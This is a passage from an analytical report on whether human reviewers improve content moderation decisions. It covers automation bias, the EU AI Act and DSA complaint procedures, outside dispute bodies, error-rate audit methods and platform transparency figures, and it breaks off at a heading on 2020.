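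Measuring how often reviewers correct planted errors reliably takes a large number of them. If one reviewer corrects 15 of 20, their true correction rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 95%. If a team corrects 750 of 1,000, the estimate is 75%, accurate to about three percentage points. Planted cases are therefore much better for judging a queue, a language or an interface than for punishing an individual. They must also look like ordinary work, because reviewers who recognise a test will take more care over it. The test posts must never trigger action against a real user.

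#### Written reasons

Requiring reviewers to write reasons makes it harder for them to click through cases, but the evidence for this requirement is modest. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI had extracted from tables of company emissions. Their accuracy was 68% when they had to correct each error they found, and 66% when they did not. People with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected.

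The German participants all had to write reasons, and those given a single wrong suggestion still chose the wrong provision more than half the time. Someone who has accepted a wrong answer can usually find a reason for it, and a language model can now write one for them. Reasons are more useful if reviewers have to cite something in the post, such as the words that make it a threat. This also gives the next reviewer something to check.

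### Quotas, trauma and lawsuits

None of these designs will help much if reviewers lack the time to use them. In 2019 Casey Newton reported for The Verge on moderators at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, who handled up to 400 posts a day at less than 30 seconds each. Their accuracy target was 95%, and they could lose their jobs over a handful of errors a week. Under such pressure, reviewers can protect their jobs by agreeing with the expected answer. Conditions vary between companies and have changed since 2019, but any employer that combines a speed quota with an accuracy score gives reviewers the same incentive.

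Outsourcing can make this worse. A contractor's staff apply rules they did not write, using software they cannot change. If they notice that a classifier keeps mistaking a dialect word for a slur, their manager may have no one to tell. A platform that pays its contractor per decision also gives it a reason to keep reviews short.

The content itself harms moderators. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that links moderation to distress, burnout, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and notes that the strain drives some moderators to quit. Exhausted moderators check less carefully, and when experienced ones leave, the team loses their knowledge of the rules and local slang.

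Park's team tested whether software could protect moderators by softening hate speech. They divided 80 participants into four groups, which judged 100 comments. One group saw the original text, another saw versions that hid the target, and a third saw versions with toned-down language. The fourth saw versions with both changes and could click to reveal the original. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, so softening the text did not make the decisions noticeably worse.

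The filter did not reduce fatigue or improve participants' mood, but in interviews they said it gave them time to prepare and helped keep hateful opinions from starting to seem normal. The second benefit could affect the quality of reviews, since a moderator who has got used to hate may overlook it. Earlier experiments with blurred or grey images improved moderators' mood without reducing accuracy, but the harm in text lies largely in its meaning, which the moderator still has to understand. Shorter shifts and a mix of other work therefore seem safer than relying on a filter alone, though a single session can't show how years of exposure affect people.

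Moderators have taken these harms to court. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who had developed PTSD and other conditions. In Kenya, more than 180 moderators sued Meta and its contractors in 2023 over their dismissal and working conditions. Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the case could go ahead. That December, the moderators' side filed medical reports of PTSD diagnoses for more than 140 of them.

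These lawsuits seek compensation for workers, but they could also lead to better reviews if companies respond with counselling, more time for each decision and lower quotas. They also make human review more expensive, which gives companies another reason to replace it with language models.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in education, asylum and criminal justice. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must enable the people who oversee them "to remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025).

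Little in the legislative history explains why lawmakers chose to name automation bias in the AI Act. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned it. The fullest explanation that Laux and Ruschemeier found is an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that people may trust AI more than their own judgement and mentioned experiments on the problem. The final preamble leaves this explanation out.

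Content moderation falls outside Article 14 because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Parliament tried to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final agreement dropped them. The preamble leaves AI models built into very large platforms mainly to the DSA's risk rules. The Commission can extend the high-risk list, so moderation could come under Article 14 later. For now, the DSA requires "appropriately qualified staff" for complaints but does not mention automation bias.

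Laux and Ruschemeier identify weaknesses in the EU AI Act's oversight duty that are relevant to anyone drafting a similar duty for content moderation. Article 14 binds the provider, but the organisation using the system controls workload, training and the working environment, which all affect automation bias. They argue that this organisation should share the duty, because Article 26 already requires it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The split would matter less for a company like Meta, which develops and uses its own moderation software, than for a small forum that buys a classifier.

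A duty to make people aware of the bias may also achieve very little. Providers could satisfy a narrow reading of it by adding a warning to the instructions, and the moderation experiments provide no evidence that a warning would be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier think the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research, so that the requirements can change with the evidence.

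Proving a breach is harder still. One wrong decision doesn't show that a reviewer deferred to the machine, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps. They see testing an oversight arrangement by experiment as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Moderation is better suited to such tests than most fields, because reviewers make thousands of similar decisions and a platform can plant test cases among them. Experts would have to agree on the right decision in each test case, which rules out posts like the Pakistani speech.

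A law that names only automation bias also encourages companies to design systems that people overrule too often, because it creates no comparable duty to avoid rejecting good advice. In moderation, a reviewer could restore a real threat in order to look independent. A better rule would require platforms to measure, for each language, how often reviewers correct the software's mistakes and how often they overturn its correct decisions. Reviewers should take this test at their normal working speed, because a platform could otherwise pass by giving them five minutes a case on the day of the inspection.

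## Running the complaint stage

Most legal duties to involve a person apply only after a user complains, and EU law has the most detailed rules for this stage. A complaint can fail at any step between the platform's first notice and the decision of an outside dispute body, and one that fails at the start never reaches a human reviewer.

### Notice and filing

People can complain only about decisions they know of. For *Rights without reach*, the German organisation HateAid tested what happens to people who report illegal content. It reported 301 posts and comments on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers had judged each one very likely to be illegal, mostly as incitement, insults or defamation. HateAid then filed 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to outside dispute bodies.

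YouTube confirmed that it had received every report, but sent no decision on 48% of them in 2024 and 34% in 2025. It had no complaint procedure for reported comments. YouTube still maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin. TikTok's confirmations had no reference number, so a person who had reported several comments could not tell which one an answer concerned. Facebook and Instagram handled this much better, emailing a reference number and a copy of the report.

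Users who report content under a platform's own rules, rather than as illegal, may also give up the right to an appeal without noticing. Platforms separate the two kinds of report, but a label such as "bullying or harassment" doesn't show that it leads to a report under the platform's rules. On Facebook, HateAid needed five clicks to report a threat under the platform's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. X accepted no complaint when it rejected a report made under its own rules, which HateAid considers a breach of the DSA.

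Suspended users can usually appeal by logging in to the suspended account and looking for the option there, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Digital Services Act User Support Guide*. This is little help to someone who has lost the account to a hacker, and Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about hacked accounts either.

### What the user may add

Under the commitments that the European Commission made binding in November 2026, Meta must let Facebook and Instagram users in the EU explain their complaints and attach evidence.

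Meta must also let users reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20. It has to drop prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before they report, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026). Meta has until the end of March 2027 to make the changes, almost three years after the Commission opened the case on 30 April 2024.

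The European Commission has closed this part of the case without a fine. Ströbele Romero reports that other parts continue, including those on disinformation and the visibility of political content. In its preliminary findings on scam advertisements, the Commission also criticised the tools Meta gives users to report them. None of the open parts concerns the complaint system.

Anyone can easily check the commitments by counting clicks, and they should bring more cases to Meta's attention. But they set no time limit for lifting a wrongful ban. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored wants the Commission to press for one.

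### Who reads the complaint and what comes back

Under the more natural reading of Article 20(6), a person must take part in deciding each complaint. HateAid doubts that this always happens. In 2024, TikTok processed 76% of its complaints in exactly 30 minutes. X processed 88% in less than an hour, although its transparency report describes human oversight of every complaint.

These times are suspicious, but they don't prove that software decided alone. A reviewer can recognise a crude insult in seconds, and a system that sends out answers every half hour would produce TikTok's pattern even if people had made the decisions. The platforms could settle the question with logs showing when a reviewer opened each complaint, and regulators should ask for them.

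Facebook answered HateAid's complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, but the answers were no better. In 2024, it took more than a week to answer half of the complaints. In 2025, it answered 94% of them within three days and rejected almost all of them.

The platform's answer must give reasons and tell the user about outside dispute bodies. Appeals Centre Europe says platforms have made no progress on telling users about these bodies. In August 2025 TikTok told a network of dispute bodies that it expected to improve its information for users by the end of the year, but it did not reply when the network asked again in December. Users who have just lost an appeal are the most likely to need an outside body and the easiest for the platform to inform.

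### Why reversal rates mislead

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions in the first two years of the DSA, or about 226,000 a day, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. These almost 50 million reversals benefited users substantially, whether a person or software made them. People who complain are not a random sample of users, so the 30% does not mean that platforms get 30% of all moderation decisions wrong.

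The hypothetical platform from the earlier staffing example removes 420,000 posts a day, 20,000 of them wrongly. Suppose 30% of users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, as do 4% of those whose posts were correctly removed. That makes 6,000 justified complaints and 16,000 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 6,000 of the 22,000 removals, or 27%. The true error rate is 4.8%, so the reversal rate makes the software look almost six times worse than it is. It also leaves out the 14,000 wrongful removals that nobody complained about.

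The rate also changes with how easy it is to complain and how good the reviewers are. All the cases below start from the same 20,000 wrongful removals.

| Complaint system | Complaints | Reversed | Reversal rate | Mistakes left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with perfect reviewers | 22,000 | 6,000 | 27% | 14,000 |
| Hard to use: 10% of wrongly and 0.5% of rightly affected users complain | 4,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 18,000 |
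| Easy to use: 60% and 20% complain | 92,000 | 12,000 | 13% | 8,000 |
| As in the first row, but reviewers recognise only one mistake in three | 22,000 | 2,000 | 9% | 18,000 |

A platform whose complaint form discourages nearly everyone leaves as many users without a remedy as one whose team misses most mistakes, yet the first reports a reversal rate of 50% and the second 9%. The system that is easiest to use corrects the most mistakes, and its reversal rate is fairly low. If Meta's reversal rate falls after it introduces the text box, that could therefore be good news.

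The success rate of complaints also depends on what a company counts as a complaint. Tumblr received 153 appeals in the second half of 2025 from people who had reported content, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*. It classed 144 as invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision, rejected eight and approved one. The success rate is therefore about 1% of all appeals or 11% of valid ones, and with so few cases neither figure is good evidence of how well Tumblr's reviewers perform.

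One great advantage of complaints is that users do much of the sorting. If reviewers spend five minutes on each case, they will find one mistake for every 18 minutes of work by checking the 22,000 complaints, compared with one every 105 minutes by checking all 420,000 removals.

### What happened to HateAid's complaints

HateAid's study avoids part of the selection problem because its lawyers decided what was illegal before seeing how the platforms responded. Platforms removed 44% of the content after a first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. Internal complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. After every available remedy, including the outside bodies, 57% of the content had come down.

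| Platform | Removed after a report or complaint, 2024 | Removed after a report or complaint, 2025 | Successful complaints, 2024 | Successful complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% | 37.5% | 6% or none |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% | 33% | None |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% | 19% | None |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% | None | None |
| X | About 74% | About 74% | 18% | 21% |

The study gives Facebook's 2025 success rate as 6% in one place and zero in another. YouTube's zeros partly reflect how hard it was to file a complaint there.

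Meta relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. That should not have affected illegal content, but HateAid found that comments similar to those Meta had removed in 2024 now stayed up. TikTok's results need a different explanation. Complaints to TikTok became less successful even though its moderation of this content improved overall. It removed 46% of the content after the first report in 2025, up from 26% in 2024, so the cases left for the complaint stage may have been harder.

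TikTok handled reports of "algospeak", in which users disguise slurs and threats with emojis or foreign characters, particularly badly. In 2024 it made no decision on 71% of these reports for at least three months. People can often read such comments easily, so a human reviewer would probably help.

HateAid says its results are not representative. It chose the content by hand and from its own counselling work, and no court confirmed that the posts were illegal. With 134 complaints spread over five platforms and two years, a few decisions either way could change a platform's percentage considerably. The study also covers only content that stayed up, so it can't show how well the platforms correct wrongful removals. But HateAid knows the law and writes careful reports, so an ordinary user might well do worse.

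### Taking the case outside

An outside dispute body may be the first place where a user can be sure a person will look at the case. Nine certified bodies work together in a network. They charge users little or nothing, and users can go to them without complaining to the platform first. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but need not follow the decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. It decided 10,285, taking 65 days on average. In 1,714 cases it examined the content and disagreed with the platform, and in 1,193 it agreed. In the other 7,378 (72% of decisions), the platform did not send the content, and the centre made a "default decision" for the user without reviewing it.

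Appeals Centre Europe found against the platform in 59% of the cases it could examine. Including default decisions raises the figure to 88%, but a reviewer found a mistake by the platform in only 17% of all decisions. The 59% figure is the most informative of the three, but it has the same selection problem as internal complaints, since people and campaign groups choose which cases to submit.

Default decisions are most common where users have lost the most. The centre can follow a link to a post that is still up, but once a platform has removed a post or closed an account, often only the platform still has the evidence. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions and had been able to review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 such cases. The centre overturned only 35% of the suspensions it could review,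 so many users who won by default might have lost if it had reviewed their cases.

Platforms sometimes tell the centre they cannot find the content. Thomas Hughes, who runs the centre, said in Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* that they often cite "operational limitations". Privacy can also be a real difficulty. In 2025 YouTube said the centre lacked the safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two have since reached an agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

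If technical problems prevent a company from retrieving the post that led to a ban, its complaint reviewers may not have seen the post either. If so, they could hardly have given the user a meaningful review.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, had similar trouble. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives User Rights' figures for 2025. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in the system's success, but not all of the figures are flattering.

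| | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 | User Rights, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | More than 24,000 | 8,749 |
| Cases it could not take | Just under half | 4,281 |
| Platform wrong, where the body reviewed the substance | 59% | 72.1% |
| Decided without the necessary content or information | 72% of all decisions | 66% of decisions on restricted content that the platform was expected to supply |
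| Platform compliance | No consistent data | About 90% at TikTok, 13% at Meta |

User Rights' compliance figures include cases in which it agreed with the platform, where compliance is easy. It also reports that complainants ultimately got what they asked for in 69% of cases at TikTok and 53% at LinkedIn, but in fewer than 7% at Meta.

Some platforms correct themselves as soon as the outside dispute body forwards the user's explanation. This ended 35.8% of User Rights' completed cases, though the share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. It is probably the form of outside review that takes the least work, because the dispute body doesn't have to decide anything. Such a quick correction also suggests that the platform could have fixed the mistake at the internal complaint stage.

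HateAid's 50 cases show that the dispute bodies can fail users too. Only half had led to a decision by the end of the study, although the law normally gives the bodies 90 days. The Maltese body ADROIT decided none of its 11 cases, and the Austrian body RTR decided one of 14. When a body found content illegal and asked for its removal, the platform took it down about two-thirds of the time. User Rights performed best: platforms removed 73% of the content in its cases.

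### Mistakes that nobody complains about

Complaints work best for users who know about a decision, care enough to contest it and can show why it was wrong. They are much less useful against hidden restrictions. X did not tell Danny Mekić that it had hidden his account from search, and users who only see their audience shrink may attribute this to something else, such as their own writing. Human review at the complaint stage cannot help these users until the platform notifies them of the restriction.

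Content wrongly left up is also hard to correct through complaints, because someone other than its author has to find it, report it and then contest the platform's refusal to act. A person who receives a threat may do all that, but members of a closed group who enjoy one another's racist jokes will not. On the hypothetical platform, 40,000 violating posts stay up every day, and the complaint system can correct only those that someone reports first.

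Campaign groups can fill some of this gap. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 posts submitted by three organisations and found that platforms had wrongly left up 68% of them. For digiQ, a Slovak group that mostly submitted hate speech in Slovak, the figure was 84%. But the centre knows of only a handful of cases where the platforms then acted. Hughes (2026) argues in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that the decisions are still valuable because they reveal patterns of failure that regulators can use. That is reasonable, since 1,000 Slovak, Polish and Balkan cases are better evidence of a language problem than a few anecdotes. But the decisions do less for the people the posts attack, because most of the posts are still online.

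A complaint rule could also help some of the users who never complain. When a reviewer corrects a mistake that is likely to recur, the rule could require the platform to find other removals with the same cause and restore those posts. This would not fix kinds of mistakes that nobody complains about, so the platform would still have to sample uncontested removals.

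## Testing whether human review reduces errors

Complaints reveal only the mistakes that users contest. To find out whether reviewers make decisions more accurate, an auditor has to sample decisions at random and measure the error rates of the software alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together.

### How to run the audit

The auditor first chooses which decisions to test. Each sample should cover a single policy area, language, product and period, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison recommend in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees. A low error rate for nudity in English does not predict the error rate for threats in Urdu. If the law requires people to check removals, the auditor samples removals. If reviewers are also supposed to find missed violations, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from posts that stayed up.

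A panel of experts then decides the right answer for each post. They must know the language and the rule, see the whole post in context, and judge it independently of each other. They must not see what the software, the reviewer or the complaints team decided, because that could sway them. Some of the experts should come from outside the company. Agarwal and colleagues warn that software, reviewers and auditors with the same training may all misread a rule in the same way, in which case the audit will find few mistakes.

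The software's decisions are already on record. To measure the reviewers alone, the auditor gives the sampled posts to ordinary reviewers with the software's verdict hidden. Other reviewers, assigned at random, get the same posts with the verdict shown as usual. Both groups should work at their normal speed and not know which posts are part of the test.

Using the same posts throughout matters because platforms give people different kinds of posts from those they leave to software. In their study of Bluesky, Singh and colleagues agreed with 90.3% of the labels that software usually applies and 75.5% of those that people usually apply. Because the software mostly labels sexual images, while people have to decide what counts as rude, this difference does not show that the software is better.

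If reviewers do better without the software's verdict than with it, automation bias is a likely cause, and the platform should hide the verdict. If the software alone does best, the reviewers would be more useful elsewhere.

The sample has to be large. A sample of 1,000 removals with a 5% error rate contains only about 50 mistakes. If reviewers catch 15 of them, their true catch rate could be from about 19% to 44%. With 10,000 removals, the margin shrinks to about four percentage points either way, but three experts spending two minutes each on every post would need 1,000 hours in total. A large platform can do this once or twice a year for its most important rules, but not for every rule in every language.

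### When the experts disagree

Two members of Singh's team judged whether 2,000 Bluesky posts were safe or unsafe. They agreed on 1,827 (91%), and a third person settled the rest. Two people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 56% of the posts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. It is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa here was 0.80. For 289 harder posts, which resembled harmful ones but carried no label, it was 0.63.

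Those are respectable scores, but disagreement over 9% of posts makes it hard to measure an error rate of 5%. A majority vote gives every post an answer but hides how many votes were close. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes using such a method to estimate the share of the company's removals that were correct. Two people may label a sampled post, and a third breaks any tie.

It is better to count the disputed posts both ways, once as correct removals and once as errors. Suppose the panel agrees that 9,300 of 10,000 removals were right and 300 were wrong, but splits over the other 400. The software's error rate is then between 3% and 7%. The audit shows that review helps only if review reduces errors under both counts. The rule may be too vague to have a right answer for the disputed posts, and rewriting it could do more good than hiring reviewers.

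Reviewers can also disagree because some of them lack context. Singh's team saw replies without the posts they answered. The team agreed with Bluesky's "unsafe" judgment on 90.9% of labelled standalone posts, but on only 71.5% of labelled replies. For posts labelled rude, most of which were replies, the figure was 50.9%. Bluesky's moderators might have seen the whole conversation, so some of their apparent mistakes may actually be the researchers'.

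Labelling standards can also drift over time. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates the prevalence of nudity on Instagram at 0.06% to 0.07% in one quarter and 0.09% to 0.11% in the next. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflows, which affected how people labelled the samples. An auditor comparing error rates before and after a new review requirement should therefore shuffle the two samples together and have one panel label them.

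### The break-even rule

Reviewers correct some mistakes and make others. Suppose software wrongly removes a share *p* of the posts it takes down. Reviewers check every removal, catch a share *c* of the mistakes, and wrongly reverse a share *w* of the correct removals. The error rate after review is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*w*, which adds the mistakes they missed to the ones they introduced. This is lower than *p* only if

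*p* · *c* > (1 − *p*) · *w*

If 500 of a platform's 10,000 removals are wrong, reviewers who catch 30% of the mistakes restore 150 posts and leave 350 wrongly removed. If they also wrongly reverse 1% of the 9,500 correct removals, they put 95 violating posts back online. Review then reduces total errors modestly, from 500 to 445.

A second team catches 70% of the mistakes but wrongly reverses 5% of the correct removals. Only 150 posts stay wrongly removed, but 475 violations return, for a total of 625 errors. Although this team catches more than twice as many of the software's mistakes as the first, the platform would make fewer errors without it. With *p* at 5%, a team that catches 70% of mistakes reduces total errors only if it reverses less than about 3.7% of correct removals.

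The limit gets tighter as software improves. If only 100 of the 10,000 removals were wrong, the first team, with the same accuracy as before, would correct 30 and create 99 new errors, raising the total from 100 to 169. A review requirement that helped when a legislature passed it can therefore become harmful a few years later, which is a good reason to repeat the audit.

The same formula applies to posts that stay up, where the mistakes are missed violations. On the hypothetical platform from the staffing example, about one unreviewed post in 2,500 broke a rule. Reviewers who caught 70% of those violations would make more errors than they fixed if they wrongly removed more than about one harmless post in 3,600. Few people are that careful, so a platform that looks for missed violations needs to concentrate on suspicious posts or require a second opinion before removing anything.

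### Weighing the two kinds of error

Errors rarely do equal harm, so they should not all count the same, as they have so far. Let *R* be the harm of a wrongful removal and *M* the harm of putting a violation back online. Review then reduces harm only if *p* · *c* · *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) · *w* · *M*.

For mild nudity, a platform might decide that wrongly removing an artist's picture is twice as bad as showing a picture that breaks the rules. For threats, it might decide that restoring one threat is as bad as ten wrongful removals.

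| | Wrongful removals | Violations restored | Total errors | Harm if wrongful removals count double | Harm if restored violations count tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Catch 30%, wrongly reverse 1% | 350 | 95 | 445 | 795 | 1,300 |
| Catch 70%, wrongly reverse 5% | 150 | 475 | 625 | 775 | 4,900 |

For nudity, the second team has slightly the best result, even though it made more errors than the software alone. For threats, both teams do more harm than good, including the one that reduced the number of errors.

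There is no neutral way to choose these weights. A group that defends free expression will choose different ones from a group that supports victims of harassment, and a company could choose weights that favour its current arrangement. The company should fix and publish the weights before anyone sees the results, and should also publish the unweighted counts so that critics can apply their own weights.

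### Accuracy figures in the 2026 reports

Outsiders can't run this audit because they don't have the posts or the reviewers, so they have to rely on what platforms disclose. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy shows how little they could learn from the older disclosures. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Meta had probably restricted more posts that broke no rules, but outsiders couldn't tell how many.

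The first reports on the European Commission's standard template, covering the second half of 2025, contain more useful figures. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, and recall is the share of violations the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were correct, including decisions to leave posts alone. Trujillo and colleagues collected what eight platforms reported about their automated tools.

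| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

The accuracy column is the least informative, because if 1% of posts break the rules, software that never removes anything is 99% accurate. Facebook could report 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, while its tools missed nearly half of all violations.

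If YouTube's reported recall is right, its tools catch about one violation in 670. For advertisements, it reported a recall of 99.96%. The tools for ordinary videos and comments may find almost nothing, but it seems more likely that YouTube calculates the figure in an unusual way. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the DSA does not define accuracy. A platform can calculate it by rechecking a random sample of decisions or by counting the decisions that users failed to overturn. Under the second method, rejecting more complaints makes the software look more accurate.

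Meta used a version of the second method until recently. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate was higher in every language, ranging from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. This is probably because the overall rate also covers other kinds of action, such as closing fake accounts, which Meta seldom reverses. Meta cautions that the rate includes some actions that were not errors and omits errors that were never reversed.

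In December 2025, Meta began publishing estimates of precision (the share of removals that were correct) based on random samples. Experts it had commissioned had asked for these estimates more than six years earlier. Meta acknowledged in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that about one removal in ten was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

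This 91% is lower than the 96% that Facebook reported for its automated tools in the EU, but the difference doesn't show that reviewers make moderation worse. The 91% is a worldwide figure for a later period and covers decisions by software and people together, so the comparison can't isolate what the people contribute. The DSA's reporting rules don't fill this gap, because they require accuracy figures for automated tools but not for reviewers.

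Comparing languages or years is also hard. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Changes in what platforms count also make periods hard to compare. TikTok reported 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025 and 112 million for the second, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, but the later total included comments for the first time.

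#### What successful complaints can prove

Reversal rates are poor estimates of the error rate, but Agarwal and colleagues showed that the same records can establish a minimum for it. If a platform admits on appeal that 47,000 of a million removals were wrong, at least 4.7% were wrong, even if the users who appealed were unrepresentative. If the platform had promised an error rate below 3%, it broke that promise. This conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were not real corrections, for example because a user supplied new evidence.

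Dividing reversals by removals gives a minimum error rate only if the reversals come from those same removals. Facebook reported removing 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU in the first half of 2025 and restoring 786,034 posts after complaints. That suggests an error rate of at least 3.3%, but Meta notes that some of the restored posts were removed in an earlier period, so 3.3% isn't a strict minimum. The DSA also doesn't require platforms to commit to an error rate in advance, so there is usually no commitment to check the results against.

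Agarwal and colleagues also warn against the shortcut of checking whether reversals exceed the highest number of errors consistent with the platform's own audit. Reversals above that limit probably mean that the audit or the records are faulty. But moderation may still be very poor when reversals stay within the limit, because a sound audit of worse moderation would set a higher limit.

### The EU database of statements of reasons

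A platform that restricts content in the EU must normally send a copy of its statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The eight platforms in Trujillo's study submitted 630 million statements for the second half of 2025. Each statement indicates whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated, so the database seems like a good place to find out where people are involved.

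The database entries often contradict the platforms' own reports. Facebook and Instagram marked no decisions as fully automated, although they reported extensive automated moderation elsewhere. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already noted this contradiction. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation and reported making almost all of them on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. Pinterest marked 99% of its decisions as partially automated in the database but claimed very high levels of full automation in its report.

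Even the totals differ between the platforms' own reports and the database. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative against content that broke its terms, excluding advertisements, but the database contains about 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions, but the database contains none. These gaps don't show which source is right. The platforms may have counted different things or interpreted "automated" differently.

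*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that the form's categories overlap and fit some kinds of service badly, which may partly explain why platforms so often choose a catch-all category.

Even if every entry were accurate, the database couldn't show whether human review reduces errors, because it doesn't contain the posts needed to check whether a decision was correct. An entry marked "partially automated" could mean that an expert spent ten minutes on a video or that a reviewer clicked "confirm" after two seconds. For someone studying human review, the database is most useful for finding contradictions that regulators can ask about.

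### Independent audits

Very large platforms must also pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance with the DSA. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) found that positive opinions rose from 72% in the first year to 79% in the second, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. Content moderation and transparency reporting remained weak areas.

A positive opinion means that the auditor thinks the platform met a legal duty, not that it makes fewer mistakes. A platform could have qualified staff, a working complaint system and good records, and still employ the second team in the example above. Davy observes that the early audits barely address how to measure whether moderation works.

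That is a missed opportunity, because these auditors are among the few outsiders entitled to see a platform's internal data. They could draw a random sample, appoint a panel and report *p*, *c* and *w* for a few important rules. Davy also sees promise in the DSA's data access scheme for approved researchers, though it is too new to have produced much.

### Inferring human involvement from delays on Bluesky

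Bluesky's labels are public, so outsiders can examine individual decisions. Singh and colleagues used the delay before each label to infer whether a person had applied it. Bluesky's figures mostly support this method. According to its 2025 transparency report, people applied 8% of self-harm labels and 18% of nudity labels. Most of these labels arrived within seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 10 days for self-harm and more than 32 days for nudity.

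The method also detected human involvement that the 2025 report missed. Bluesky reported that people applied none of its labels for sexual drawings and other figurative art, yet the median delay was almost 11 days. According to an earlier report, this was because Bluesky mostly used this label after an artist or other user had appealed against an incorrect automated label.

A delay before a post is labelled does not prove that a person reviewed it. Half of Bluesky's 214,000 takedown labels arrived between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after the post, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of human oversight. But only about 31,000 of the roughly 210,000 posts with this label were distinct. A moderator who recognised a spam campaign could have removed thousands of copies at once, but so could a program that runs a few times a day. Nor does a quick response, such as those to HateAid's complaints, prove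 that no person was involved.

Delays also can't show whether the human reviewer improved anything. To find that out, Singh's team had to judge the posts themselves. They found that 27 of 1,000 randomly sampled posts deserved a label of some kind, and that Bluesky had labelled six of those. This is a recall of 22%, but because the sample contained so few harmful posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

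A record of which person or program took each action would make the guesswork about delays unnecessary. In 2019, volunteer moderators of 340 Reddit communities published logs that named the person or bot behind each action. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (Guo and Caine, 2025) used these logs to compare human and bot moderation. A large platform could publish similar logs with a code in place of each reviewer's name, and add how long each review took and whether it changed the software's decision. Outsiders could then see how often reviewers disagree with the software, though they would still need the posts to know which was right.

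## Deciding whether reviewers can be removed

A platform can find out what its reviewers contribute by auditing them, or by removing them and seeing what goes wrong. Large platforms have removed reviewers twice. In spring 2020, they sent reviewers home at short notice because of the pandemic. Since 2025, Meta and TikTok have been cutting reviewers by choice and giving much of the work to AI.

### When reviewers went home in 2020

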